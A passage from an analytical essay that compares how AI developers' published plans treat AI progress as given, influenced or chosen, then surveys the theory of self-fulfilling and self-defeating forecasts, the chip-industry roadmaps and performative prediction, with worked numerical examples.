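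Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and used their expectations as inputs to the model. The median result was a GDP 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario.

This defence works well for a government deciding how much unemployment insurance it may need. If AI comes to affect half of all tasks, the government faces much the same problem whichever company made it happen. The defence works less well for Anthropic's own planning. Anthropic states on its web page that the future is not predetermined and lists the factors that will shape it: what AI can do, how companies and workers adopt it, and how society shares the gains. The list leaves out Anthropic's own decisions about what to build. The economists expect future data to show which scenario the country is in, which is reasonable for an outside observer, but Anthropic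 will have produced some of those data itself.

### Amodei's objection to fixed odds

In November, Amodei took a very different view of the company's role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the chance depends on how carefully developers train their models, what safeguards they add, how well they can inspect a model's workings, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. Governments affect it too.

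He gives this as the reason for founding Anthropic. The company would publish its safety techniques for others to adopt and set an example that competitors would have to match, making the overall risk lower than if Anthropic did not exist. His evidence for this counterfactual claim is mostly anecdotal. He reports that when job candidates chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies then became much more interested in the practice.

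Amodei concedes that although a company in the lead can do more to move others towards better practices, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy on balance, but he does not estimate how much the first effect lowers the risk or how much the second may raise it.

His account of the pace of AI also differs from his earlier one in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which presents rapid progress as a trend that slow-moving legislatures have to catch up with. He bases that earlier account on scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI becomes more capable as developers use more compute, and he expects extremely powerful AI if these hold for another year or two. But developers decide how much compute to buy, so the trend could also end because they stop spending, even if the scaling laws hold.

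By November he was arguing that companies and governments should govern the pace together. He still thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. So he takes some rivals' ambitions as given while treating the pace as something Anthropic and others can influence.

### OpenAI's plans in 2023 and 2026

OpenAI had recognised its own influence years earlier in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. In one passage, OpenAI treats the path of the technology as given and says the best decisions depend on it. Elsewhere, it treats its own actions as one of the causes of that path. It intended to release gradually more powerful systems so that society had time to adapt, but warned that its releases might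 at some point accelerate an unsafe race, in which case it would significantly change this policy. It also thought that a slower transition to very powerful AI would be easier to make safe.

OpenAI's current plan gives the company a more active part. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) predict that within a few years, AI systems doing AI research will determine the pace of progress. The first of the three main goals they list for OpenAI is to build an automated AI researcher, the kind of system they expect to set that pace for everyone.

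Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Pachocki argue that people will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. That could be consistent with the 2023 plan's preference for a slower transition if automated research helped safety more than capabilities. The 2023 plan stated that safety progress should grow relative to capability progress, but the 2026 plan has no such condition. It mentions slowing down only as something the world might do together, with the help of an international organisation.

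The plan also blurs the line between forecasts and targets. In June, Altman and Pachocki described an internal belief that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company wrote in September that it was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. It also announced that it had met a goal, set the previous autumn, of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026.

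OpenAI judged that success by its own metrics, and the date was also a target it was working to meet. The company admitted in September that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Pachocki wrote at the time that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026).

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, goes further than Anthropic's three futures in treating the outcome as a choice. Altman, Brockman and the company argue for continuing to build smarter AI, but also for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, whereas Anthropic's futures assume that the level of capability follows the trend.

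Altman has also described a possible future that is distinguished by what a developer does. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI companies use.

### Google DeepMind's strategy

Google DeepMind set out its safety strategy in a 145-page paper in April 2025. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) summarises the argument that many experts now expect AGI before long, so work on keeping such systems under control cannot wait. On that account, AGI is an approaching event, and safety is the part people can choose to work on. This is a natural starting point for a safety paper, since researchers need to prepare for AGI whoever builds it.

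Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, talks about timing in a similar way. In an Axios interview quoted by Parekh in *AI*, a newsletter post, he predicted that AGI could arrive within four years, and said he was growing more confident because the industry had found the right technical path. But AGI has been his company's objective from the start. According to McDowell (2026), Hassabis told investors in 2010 that step one was to "solve intelligence" and step two was to use it to solve everything else.

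Hassabis's forecast covers the whole industry, so it depends less on one company's success than OpenAI's date for its own automated researcher does. But he decides what Google DeepMind, one of the leading competitors, works on, and his forecast presumably assumes that the company will continue its work.

### Given, influenced or chosen

The table classifies the main drivers by how each document presents them. A driver counts as "influenced" if a company could act on it only with others.

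| Document | Driver | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 essay | Whether AI keeps improving | Given | Technical limits, supplies or shocks decide it |
| Anthropic, June 2026 essay | A slowdown | Influenced | It needs several developers, and it is not one of the three futures |
| Korinek and colleagues | Reach, adoption, productivity gain and automation share | Given | The economists assume a path for each |
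| Amodei, November 2026 | Risk of disaster | Influenced | Developers and governments can both change it |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Pace of AI | Influenced | Companies and governments would govern it together |
| OpenAI, 2023 plan | Path of the technology | Given in one passage, influenced in others | OpenAI's releases could accelerate a race |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Automation of AI research | Chosen | It is OpenAI's first goal |
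| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | A slowdown | Influenced | An international body would help to coordinate it |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Capability of superintelligence relative to people | Chosen | OpenAI proposes limits on it |
| Google DeepMind, April 2025, as Axios reports | Arrival of AGI | Given | The paper's concern is how to prepare for it |

The differences seem to depend more on each document's purpose than on any settled view of how much power the company has. Developers tend to present progress as something on its way when they want governments and the public to prepare, and as a goal or responsibility when they explain what the company is for. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the forecasts depend on the goals. For example, OpenAI expects AI to be doing much of its research by March 2028, and the first place to look for the reason is the company's list of things it is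 trying to build.

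## How publishing a forecast can change the outcome

Once OpenAI publishes a date such as March 2028, the forecast can also affect the outcome through outsiders who believe it. Economists and sociologists developed much of the theory of such effects between the 1920s and the 1950s, using crop prices, bank runs and elections as examples.

### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never produce valid forecasts of the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence their own targets, explains his reasoning. A forecast with enough authority and reach changes what people do, and their actions change the outcome the forecaster was trying to predict. Morgenstern thought this problem affected all predictions about society and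 set them apart from predictions about nature.

*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) uses a standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and use their land for something else, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise a little.

If the economist corrected the forecast to allow for the farmers' response, the farmers would respond to the corrected forecast too, and it would need another correction, and so on without end. Morgenstern compared this to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. If Moriarty expects Holmes to stay on the train to Dover, Holmes should get off early. Moriarty may expect that as well, in which case Holmes should stay on.

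The sociologist Robert Merton studied the opposite effect. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an invented bank that is sound until a rumour spreads in 1932 that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to behave in ways that make it true. People now often use the term more broadly, for any forecast that makes its own outcome more likely. In a footnote, Merton called the self-defeating kind a "suicidal prophecy".

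Merton warned that self-fulfilling prophecies create a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite what happened as proof of having been right. If a rumour that a bank will fail leads people to withdraw their money and the bank fails, whoever started the rumour can truthfully say that the prediction came true. To show that the rumour caused the failure, someone has to establish what would have happened without it.

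In one of Merton's real cases, white trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that these workers were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were unemployed and shut out of union jobs took work from employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists were right that Black workers were breaking strikes, but excluding them had helped to cause it. Merton's evidence for this was that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had started to admit Black workers. He could make this comparison because some unions had changed their policy, but when a whole industry acts on one forecast, there may be nothing to compare it with.

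The investor George Soros later built a theory of financial markets on the same two-way influence between beliefs and events, which he called reflexivity. People in a market try to understand it, but they change it when they act on their beliefs. In one of his examples, banks treat the value of a building as independent of their own decisions, but property prices rise when banks lend more freely. The higher prices make existing loans look safer and encourage more lending, until the process reverses.

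### The reaction function

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied to Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because the forecaster keeps them secret. Simon considered election forecasts, which may lead voters to back the side that is ahead or the side that is behind. All three asked whether a forecaster could publish a prediction that would still be correct after everyone had reacted to it.

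Suppose the forecaster publishes a probability *p* that some event will happen. The reaction function *R*(*p*) gives the event's actual probability once people have responded to that forecast. The published forecast is accurate if

*p* = *R*(*p*)

A number that a function leaves unchanged in this way is called a fixed point.

An accurate forecast always exists if *R* is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. The difference *R*(*p*) − *p* is therefore at least zero when the forecast is 0 and at most zero when the forecast is 1. Since the difference changes without jumping, it must equal zero at some forecast, and that forecast is accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil line drawn from the left side of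 a square to the right, which must touch the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper. Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

Three invented cases show how differently people can react:

- **New technology.** The event is that a technology reaches the market within five years. Investors are readier to fund it when the forecast is high, so *R*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The forecast is self-fulfilling.
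- **Wheat glut.** The event is a glut at the next harvest. Farmers plant less wheat when the forecast is high, so *R*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.8*p*. The forecast is self-defeating.
- **Bank failure.** Depositors stay calm if the published probability of failure is below 0.5, and the actual probability is then 0.2. At 0.5 or above they rush to withdraw, and it is 0.8.

| Published forecast | New technology | Wheat glut | Bank failure |
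|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.74 | **0.20** |
| 0.5 | **0.50** | **0.50** | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.26 | **0.80** |

The bold figures mark the accurate forecasts. For the technology, *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p* gives 0.4*p* = 0.2, so only 0.5 is accurate. A forecast of 0.8 encourages investors but raises the probability only to 0.68. For the glut, *p* = 0.9 − 0.8*p* gives 1.8*p* = 0.9, so again only 0.5 is accurate.

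Suppose that people who hear no forecast behave as they would after a forecast of zero. Without a forecast, the technology has a 0.2 chance of reaching the market and the glut has a 0.9 chance of happening. Publishing a forecast of 0.5 for each raises the technology's chance by 30 percentage points and lowers the glut's by 40. Over a long series of such forecasts, both kinds of event would happen half the time, as predicted. Forecasts of coin tosses, which no forecast affects, would have the same record, so an accurate record does not show that the forecasts had no effect on the outcomes.

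Two forecasts of the bank's failure, 0.2 and 0.8, would each be accurate if published. A common scoring method takes the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Both forecasts score 0.16. Most people would want the forecaster to publish 0.2, but only because they would rather the bank survived. If the same reaction function described a useful new medicine reaching patients, they would prefer 0.8. The forecaster can't avoid the problem by staying silent, since depositors will then act on some other belief.

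*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) relates self-fulfilling and self-defeating expectations to two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy. In this model, expectations are self-fulfilling in groups made up mostly of trackers and self-defeating when the share of hermits is large enough.

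### Finding an accurate forecast

Grunberg and Modigliani proved that an accurate public forecast exists under their assumptions, but the proof doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know how people will react to the forecast. Buck thought they meant that the forecaster could keep correcting the forecast until it needed no more correction. In *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965), they replied that he had misunderstood the theorem.

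If people react strongly to a forecast, repeatedly correcting it can make it less accurate. Suppose that publishing a forecast *p* between 0.1 and 0.9 leads to the outcome *R*(*p*) = 1.1 − 1.2*p*. A forecaster who publishes 0.6 gets 0.38, then publishes 0.38 and gets 0.644, then publishes 0.644 and gets about 0.33. The error grows each time, although a forecast of 0.5 would have been right. The forecaster can calculate 0.5 by solving *R*(*p*) = *p*, but will never reach it by using each result as the next forecast.

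Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster also has to know how far people will believe the forecast. If only half the farmers in the wheat case believe it, and the rest act as if they hadn't heard it, the reaction function becomes 0.9 − 0.4*p*. The accurate forecast is then about 0.64. If the forecaster published 0.5, expecting everyone to believe it, the probability of a glut would be 0.7.

*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) analyses a forecaster whose forecast guides a policymaker's decisions. If the forecaster is uncertain how the policymaker will respond, the best forecast is generally biased, meaning that it is too high or too low on average. The best forecast is unbiased when the forecaster knows exactly what the response will be.

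A variation on the technology case shows why. Suppose the forecaster predicts that a share *p* of companies will adopt the technology, and the actual share is either 0.2 + 0.4*p* or 0.2 + 0.8*p*, with equal chances. A forecast of 0.5 leads to a share of 0.4 or 0.6, so it is right on average, with an average squared error of 0.01. A forecast of 0.4 leads to 0.36 or 0.52, so it is too low by 0.04 on average, but its average squared error is 0.008. The lower forecast has a smaller effect on adoption, so uncertainty about that effect adds less error.

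Other critics have attacked the assumption of continuity, and Harel reviews several of their objections. In a mayoral election with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can only be a multiple of 10 percent, so it can't change smoothly. People also read forecasts in round numbers, and shoppers may react differently to $39.99 and $40.

The objection about small elections seems minor. In a large electorate, vote shares can change in such small steps that a forecast can be almost exactly right, and the probability of an event can change smoothly even though the event either happens or doesn't. Thresholds are a more serious problem. If farmers all plant wheat when the forecast probability of a glut is below 0.5 and all abandon it otherwise, the actual probability might be 0.8 if they plant and 0.2 if they don't, so no forecast would be accurate. *On the predictability of economic events*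 (Jordan, 1980) also found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Harel adds two reactions that are even harder to allow for. People may set out to prove the forecaster wrong, as Moriarty would, or they may respond with something nobody has thought of yet. In Harel's example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it, and the announcement prompts an engineer to invent one that can. The physicist could not have included that invention in a reaction function. Forecasts of dangerous AI may face a similar difficulty, since forecasters often hope to prompt safety methods or laws that don't yet exist.

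### Accurate forecasts that may be undesirable

Seventy years after the original replies to Morgenstern, Perdomo (2025) proved a stronger result in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. He showed that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, without knowing the reaction function and even if that function has jumps, provided only that the outcome stays within a limited range. His work belongs to performative prediction, the branch of machine learning theory that studies predictions that change the data used to judge them.

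Perdomo requires forecasts to match outcomes on average, both overall and within many groups of cases. A doctor's forecasts of heart disease, for example, should be right on average for smokers as well as for all patients. His procedure has three steps:

1. The forecaster publishes a prediction, sees the outcome and adjusts the forecasting rule, then repeats this for many cases. The method of adjustment has to keep the average error small even against an opponent who chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast.
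2. After *n* cases, the forecaster has a list of *n* rules, one from each round.
3. For each new case, the forecaster picks a rule from the list at random and publishes its prediction.

With suitable methods of adjustment, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of cases halves it. This is the same rate as in ordinary machine learning, where predictions don't affect the data.

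The random choice lets the forecaster cope with jumps, which are common in practice. School counsellors, for instance, often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold. Perdomo gives an example in which the actual probability is *p* + 0.01 for forecasts up to 0.5 and *p* − 0.01 for forecasts above it, so any single forecast is wrong by one percentage point. If the forecaster instead publishes 0.5 half the time and 0.501 the other half, the event happens with probability 0.51 after the first forecast and 0.491 after the second. The average probability is then 0.5005, the same as the average forecast.

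Perdomo then shows that these accurate forecasts are nearly useless, because they are always close to 0.5 and so give no idea whether the event will happen. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the largest of any forecasts in this example. If the forecaster published 0 instead, the event would happen only 1 percent of the time, and the average squared error would be 0.01. Publishing 1 would do equally well, since the event would then happen 99 percent of the time. These two forecasts have the smallest error, even though each differs from the event's actual probability by one percentage point.

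A forecaster who publishes 0 or 1 can get a lower error by pushing the event towards near certainty, which researchers call steering. Perdomo argues that when forecasts affect outcomes, a good predictor has to steer as well as match outcomes. But 0 and 1 score equally well and lead to opposite results, so a low error is no guide to which way to steer, even when the event is a bank failure and one of those results is a disaster. A forecaster rewarded only for a low error has a reason to make the world more predictable, whether or not that makes it better. Perdomo notes that the score can instead reward the outcomes people want, but then somebody has to decide what those are.

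The procedure also needs many similar cases. Hospitals and schools have these, but the first automation of AI research will happen only once. A developer that publishes a date for it can't try out a series of dates and watch how its rivals respond to each.

### Moore's law and the chip industry's roadmaps

Moore's law is perhaps the best-known technology forecast that may have helped to fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for a decade, reaching about 65,000 components in 1975. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling about every two years, and the industry stayed fairly close to that pace for several decades.

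The forecast could have helped by coordinating investment. To make smaller transistors, a chipmaker needs new machines to print the circuits, new light-sensitive chemicals and new design software, many of them from separate suppliers that have to start work years ahead. A supplier has nobody to sell to if it finishes two years before the others, and it loses its customers if it finishes two years late. Each supplier therefore wants to move at the pace it expects of the rest, much like Palacio-Vera's trackers. The industry might have been able to keep to any of several paces this way, and a forecast that everyone believed could have determined which one it followed.

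The industry organised itself around such forecasts. From the early 1990s, US chipmakers published joint roadmaps that gave expected dates for each generation of chips and listed the technical problems companies had to solve to meet those dates. An international version followed later in the decade and lasted until 2016. In the 1990s, Moore described his law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies believed they would fall behind if they did not keep to its pace.

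Chipmakers beat some of the roadmaps' dates, though, so the forecasts were not simply self-fulfilling. The 1994 edition forecast chips with features of 0.18 micrometres in 2001 and 0.13 micrometres in 2004, but chipmakers reached these sizes in about 1999 and 2001. Companies may have treated the published dates as a pace to beat, in which case publishing the roadmap sped up the industry and made the forecast wrong. Alternatively, the technology may have been easier to develop than the planners expected.

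A later roadmap was wrong in the other direction. In 2001 it projected that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but most of those on sale that year ran at below 4 because faster chips got too hot. The companies had a shared target and strong commercial reasons to meet it, but they could not overcome this physical limit.

The long trend has other explanations. Moore drew his curve from chips that companies had already made, so his forecast can't have started the trend. Moore's law is therefore probably not self-fulfilling by Harel's definition, which requires that a theory's predictions were false before people believed it. From the 1970s, engineers also knew that if they shrank a transistor and lowered its voltage in proportion, it would run faster without producing more heat per unit of area. Each generation was therefore worth buying for its own sake, and the sales helped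 pay for the next one. Solar panels have also become cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades, for most of that time without any forecast of comparable authority.

Merton could compare unions that admitted Black workers with unions that did not, but there is no similar chip industry without a roadmap to use as a comparison. The evidence best fits a limited effect from the roadmaps. They probably helped suppliers have their products ready at about the same time, and may have changed the date of a given generation of chips by a year or two. They are much less likely to have caused the exponential trend itself, which began before the forecast and depended on transistors that improved as they shrank.

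## Performative prediction: models that change the data they learn from

The chip industry's planners had few chances to see how companies reacted to a roadmap, but a bank that uses a machine learning model to predict which borrowers will default may see thousands of reactions to its predictions a month. The bank charges more interest to applicants who look risky, and the higher payments push some of them into default. Its records then stop matching the data the model learned from, and its engineers usually retrain the model on the newer records.

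Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the study of this problem with *Performative Prediction*. They asked whether repeated retraining eventually settles on one model, and whether that model is a good one. The same questions apply to any planner with influence, because a plan can suit the conditions it creates even when those conditions aren't good.

### A distribution for every model

In ordinary machine learning, engineers assume that their data come from one fixed distribution, so the mix of cases stays the same whatever the model predicts. They choose the model with the lowest average loss, a number that measures how bad the model's result is on each case. Perdomo and colleagues drop the fixed distribution and keep the rest. Their framework has four parts:

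- *θ* (theta) is the model, or more exactly the set of numbers that determines its predictions. If somebody publishes a single forecast, *θ* can be the forecast itself.
- *z* is one case, such as a borrower's income and whether the borrower repaid.
- *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of cases that arises once people have reacted to the model. *D* is called the distribution map. It resembles the reaction function for a public forecast but covers a whole population of cases.
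- *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) is the loss of the model *θ* on the case *z*.

The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the cases that it produces:

PR(*θ*) = average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) when *z* comes from *D*(*θ*)

The model appears twice in this formula because changing it alters both the predictions and the cases. Retraining ignores the second effect:

1. Engineers put a model *θ*₀ into use.
2. They wait for people to react, and collect cases from *D*(*θ*₀).
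3. They find the model *θ*₁ with the lowest average loss on those cases, as if the cases would stay the same.
4. They put *θ*₁ into use and repeat the process.

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, meaning no other model does better on the data this model produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. Engineers can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to check whether it is optimal, they would need to know what data every other model would have produced.

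Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never give a reason to change them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives a medical example. A hospital model estimates which patients will probably die, and doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from those patients. The patients die, and their records support the model. Retraining on those records then corrects nothing, even if some of the patients would have lived with treatment.

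### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if people don't react too strongly. Whether a reaction is too strong depends on three constants.

The sensitivity *ε* (epsilon) limits how far the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the model. The theorem measures this movement with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that cases would have to shift to turn the old distribution into the new one. If every outcome rises by 0.5, the distance is 0.5.

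The constant *γ* (gamma) measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the model moves away from the best one for a given set of data. The constant *β* (beta) limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. Retraining converges if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

and after *k* rounds the distance to the stable model *θ*ₛ is at most

|*θ*ₖ − *θ*ₛ| ≤ (*εβ*/*γ*)ᵏ × |*θ*₀ − *θ*ₛ|

Moving the model by one unit moves the data by at most *ε*, which changes the slope of the loss by at most *βε*. Because the loss has a curvature of at least *γ*, the best model for the new data then moves by at most *βε*/*γ*. If this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the last.

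Half the squared error has *β* = *γ* = 1, so the sensitivity has to be below 1. The forecaster who faced the outcome 1.1 − 1.2*p* had a sensitivity of 1.2, which is why they could not reach the accurate forecast through repeated corrections.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can also fail when the loss is a straight line rather than a curve, however weakly people react. Suppose *θ* can be anything from −1 to 1, the outcome is 0.01*θ*, and the loss is the outcome multiplied by *θ*. If the first model is 0.5, the outcome is slightly positive, so the loss is lowest at −1 and retraining picks −1. The outcome is then slightly negative, so retraining picks 1, and the model alternates between the two extremes forever. A company that always puts its whole budget into whichever option looks slightly better could switch back and forth in the same way.

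A second theorem limits the distance between any stable model and any optimal model *θ*ₒ:

|*θ*ₒ − *θ*ₛ| ≤ 2*L*ε/*γ*

Here *L* is the most that the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. To derive the limit, let *d* be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is at least *γd*²/2 higher than the stable model's, because the loss curves upward. Deploying the optimal model changes the data, which can lower its loss by at most *Lεd*. The optimal model must be at least as good overall, so *γd*²/2 can't exceed *Lεd*, and *d* can't exceed 2*Lε*/*γ*.

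This is a limit on how much a planner can lose by assuming that its decisions don't affect the conditions it plans for. A planner whose sensitivity is close to zero loses almost nothing. With more influence, the limit may be too loose to help, and Fybish and Susnjak point out that retraining can even settle on the model with the highest performative risk.

In an invented example, a trader who profits from large price movements in either direction publishes a forecast *θ*, and the price then moves by 0.5*θ* on average. The trader's loss is half the squared error minus the square of the price movement. The trader treats the size of the movement as beyond their control, so each retraining halves the forecast, which settles at 0. But at 0 the price doesn't move on average, and the trader's average loss is higher than at any other forecast.

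### A worked example

Suppose an industry association forecasts how much companies will spend next year on a hazardous technology, in billions of dollars. Companies spend more when they expect others to, so after a forecast of *θ* they spend 1 + 0.5*θ* on average. The association wants to be accurate, but it also counts 0.2 of harm for each billion spent:

loss = ½(*z* − *θ*)² + 0.2*z*

The sensitivity is 0.5, and *β* and *γ* are both 1, so retraining converges. Each round halves the forecast's distance from 2, where companies spend exactly what the association predicted. If the association first forecasts 1, companies spend 1.5. It then forecasts 1.5 and they spend 1.75, and when it forecasts 1.75 they spend 1.875. The harm term has no effect on this process, because retraining treats the spending as given.

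To find the optimum, the association has to put its own influence into the formula. Leaving out random variation, which adds the same amount to every option, the performative risk is

PR(*θ*) = ½(1 − 0.5*θ*)² + 0.2(1 + 0.5*θ*)

This is lowest where −0.5(1 − 0.5*θ*) + 0.1 = 0, which gives *θ* = 1.6. Companies then spend 1.8 on average.

| | Stable forecast | Optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | 2.0 | 1.6 |
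| Average spending | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Loss from error | 0 | 0.02 |
| Loss from harm | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The association does better by publishing a forecast it knows is 0.2 too low. The two forecasts differ by 0.4. If the association may publish anything from 1 to 3, *L* is 1.7 and the theorem guarantees only that the difference is at most 1.7.

### Learning, steering and honest forecasts

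*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) splits performative risk into the model's loss on existing data and the change in that loss when the data respond to the new model. A forecaster lowers the first by learning and the second by steering.

When the association lowers its forecast from 2 to 1.6, the forecast fits the existing data less well. Companies spend 2 in that data, so the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.48. Spending then falls to 1.8, which reduces the loss by 0.10 to 0.38. Somebody who tested the lower forecast only against past records would reject it, even though it ends up with a lower loss than the original forecast.

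The association could defend its low forecast as a way to prevent harm, but the same calculation works for worse motives. If the association earned 0.2 for each billion spent, its best forecast would be 2.4. Companies would spend 2.2, so the forecast would be too high by the same 0.2. Readers who see only the published number can't tell which motive led to it.

A forecaster who cares only about accuracy can also gain by steering the outcome, and this can take much milder exaggeration than in Perdomo's example with forecasts of 0 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same model can represent two groups of companies. Suppose that 60 percent of companies in one group and 40 percent in the other would adopt a technology after a neutral forecast of 50 percent. Each percentage point that the forecast lies above or below 50 moves the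 actual share a quarter of a point in the same direction. The accurate forecasts are then about 63.3 and 36.7 percent. If the forecasts are instead 70 and 30 percent, the actual shares are 65 and 35 percent, but the average squared error across companies is slightly lower, about 0.230 instead of 0.232.

A single loss that rewards both accuracy and good outcomes doesn't show how much accuracy the forecaster gave up. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), Kim and Perdomo separate the two for cases where a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it is about. Their method first learns how outcomes respond to predictions, and someone then chooses a goal. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues note that the goal can change later without retraining, as long as the learned response is accurate enough for the new goal.

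Fybish and Susnjak report a dispute over what forecasters should do with their influence. Some say forecasters should use it to improve outcomes, while others say they should cancel it out by predicting people's reactions and adjusting the model. Khosrowi, whose work Fybish and Susnjak summarise, finds both approaches unsatisfactory, because using the influence to improve outcomes lets values shape a forecast in ways that damage its credibility, and cancelling it may give up benefits.

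In the worked example, the association might do better to keep its forecast accurate and change the outcome by other means. If it could persuade companies to cut from 1 to 0.9 the part of their spending that doesn't depend on the forecast, they would spend 1.8, as they did after the misleading forecast. The accurate forecast would also be 1.8, and the loss would be 0.36. Persuading the companies would add to that loss, but if it added less than 0.02, the association would still do better than by misleading them.

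### Performative power

Steering is useful only to somebody who can move the outcome. Hardt and colleagues call this ability performative power and define it as

*P* = largest value, over the available actions *f*, of the average over people *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_f(*u*))]

For each person or company *u*, *z*(*u*) is what happens under the firm's present policy and *z*_f(*u*) is what would happen if the firm took action *f*. Dist measures how far apart these are, and E is the expected value. *P* is therefore the largest average change the firm could cause by departing from its present policy. In the worked example, an association that now forecasts 2 and may publish anything from 1 to 3 can move average spending by at most 0.5, so its performative power is 0.5.

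Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm can gain at most 4*LP* by steering, compared with learning from past data. A firm with no power therefore gains nothing from steering, and they compare such a firm to a price-taker, a business too small to affect the market price. But the limit is little help in predicting how much a powerful firm will gain. For the association, the limit is 3.4 and the actual gain is 0.02.

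The definition depends on which actions count. An AI developer has less power over its rivals if it can only publish forecasts than if it can also release models and buy chips. The measure also captures how much people change, but not whether they are better off.

An investigator doesn't need to know a firm's aims or its market share to measure part of its power. The measured effect of any one available action is enough to show that the firm has at least that much. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe online experiments in which moving a site down from the top search position changed its traffic by as much as 66 percent. They then work through a hypothetical case:

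- A shopping site gets 80 percent of its search visitors from Google.
- 70 percent of those visitors come while the site is in one of the top two positions.
- The effect on visitors is 80 percent of the measured 66 percent, to allow for a weaker effect in second place.

Google could then influence about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or 30 percent, of the site's search traffic. The calculation assumes that one user's clicks don't affect another's. That is reasonable for searches over a short period, but AI companies watch each other closely, so an experiment on one rival would soon affect the rest.

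### Several forecasters at once

Competition can remove a firm's performative power altogether. Hardt and colleagues study two firms that offer the same service and accept applicants whose scores meet a threshold. Applicants can raise their scores by spending effort or money, and they go to the firm with the lower threshold. In equilibrium, both firms use the lowest threshold at which they don't lose money. If either raised its threshold, applicants would go to the other firm instead of changing their behaviour. In a similar result from economics, price competition between two firms selling identical goods can remove all profit.

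This result seems a poor guide to competition between AI developers. Customers can switch to another developer's model, which limits a developer's power over them. But a developer also influences rivals that copy its methods or try to match its releases, and those rivals can't escape its influence by switching supplier. Having more rivals might even increase that influence, because more companies could react to what the developer does.

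Hardt and colleagues also consider many firms that share the same loss and influence equal shares of the population. As the number of firms grows, their equilibrium approaches the stable model. If the firms cooperate, they choose the optimal model instead, as a single firm would. The spending example can show both effects. Suppose several associations each influence an equal share of the companies and care about the whole industry's spending. In equilibrium, with *C* associations, each publishes 2 − 0.2/(*C* − 0.5):

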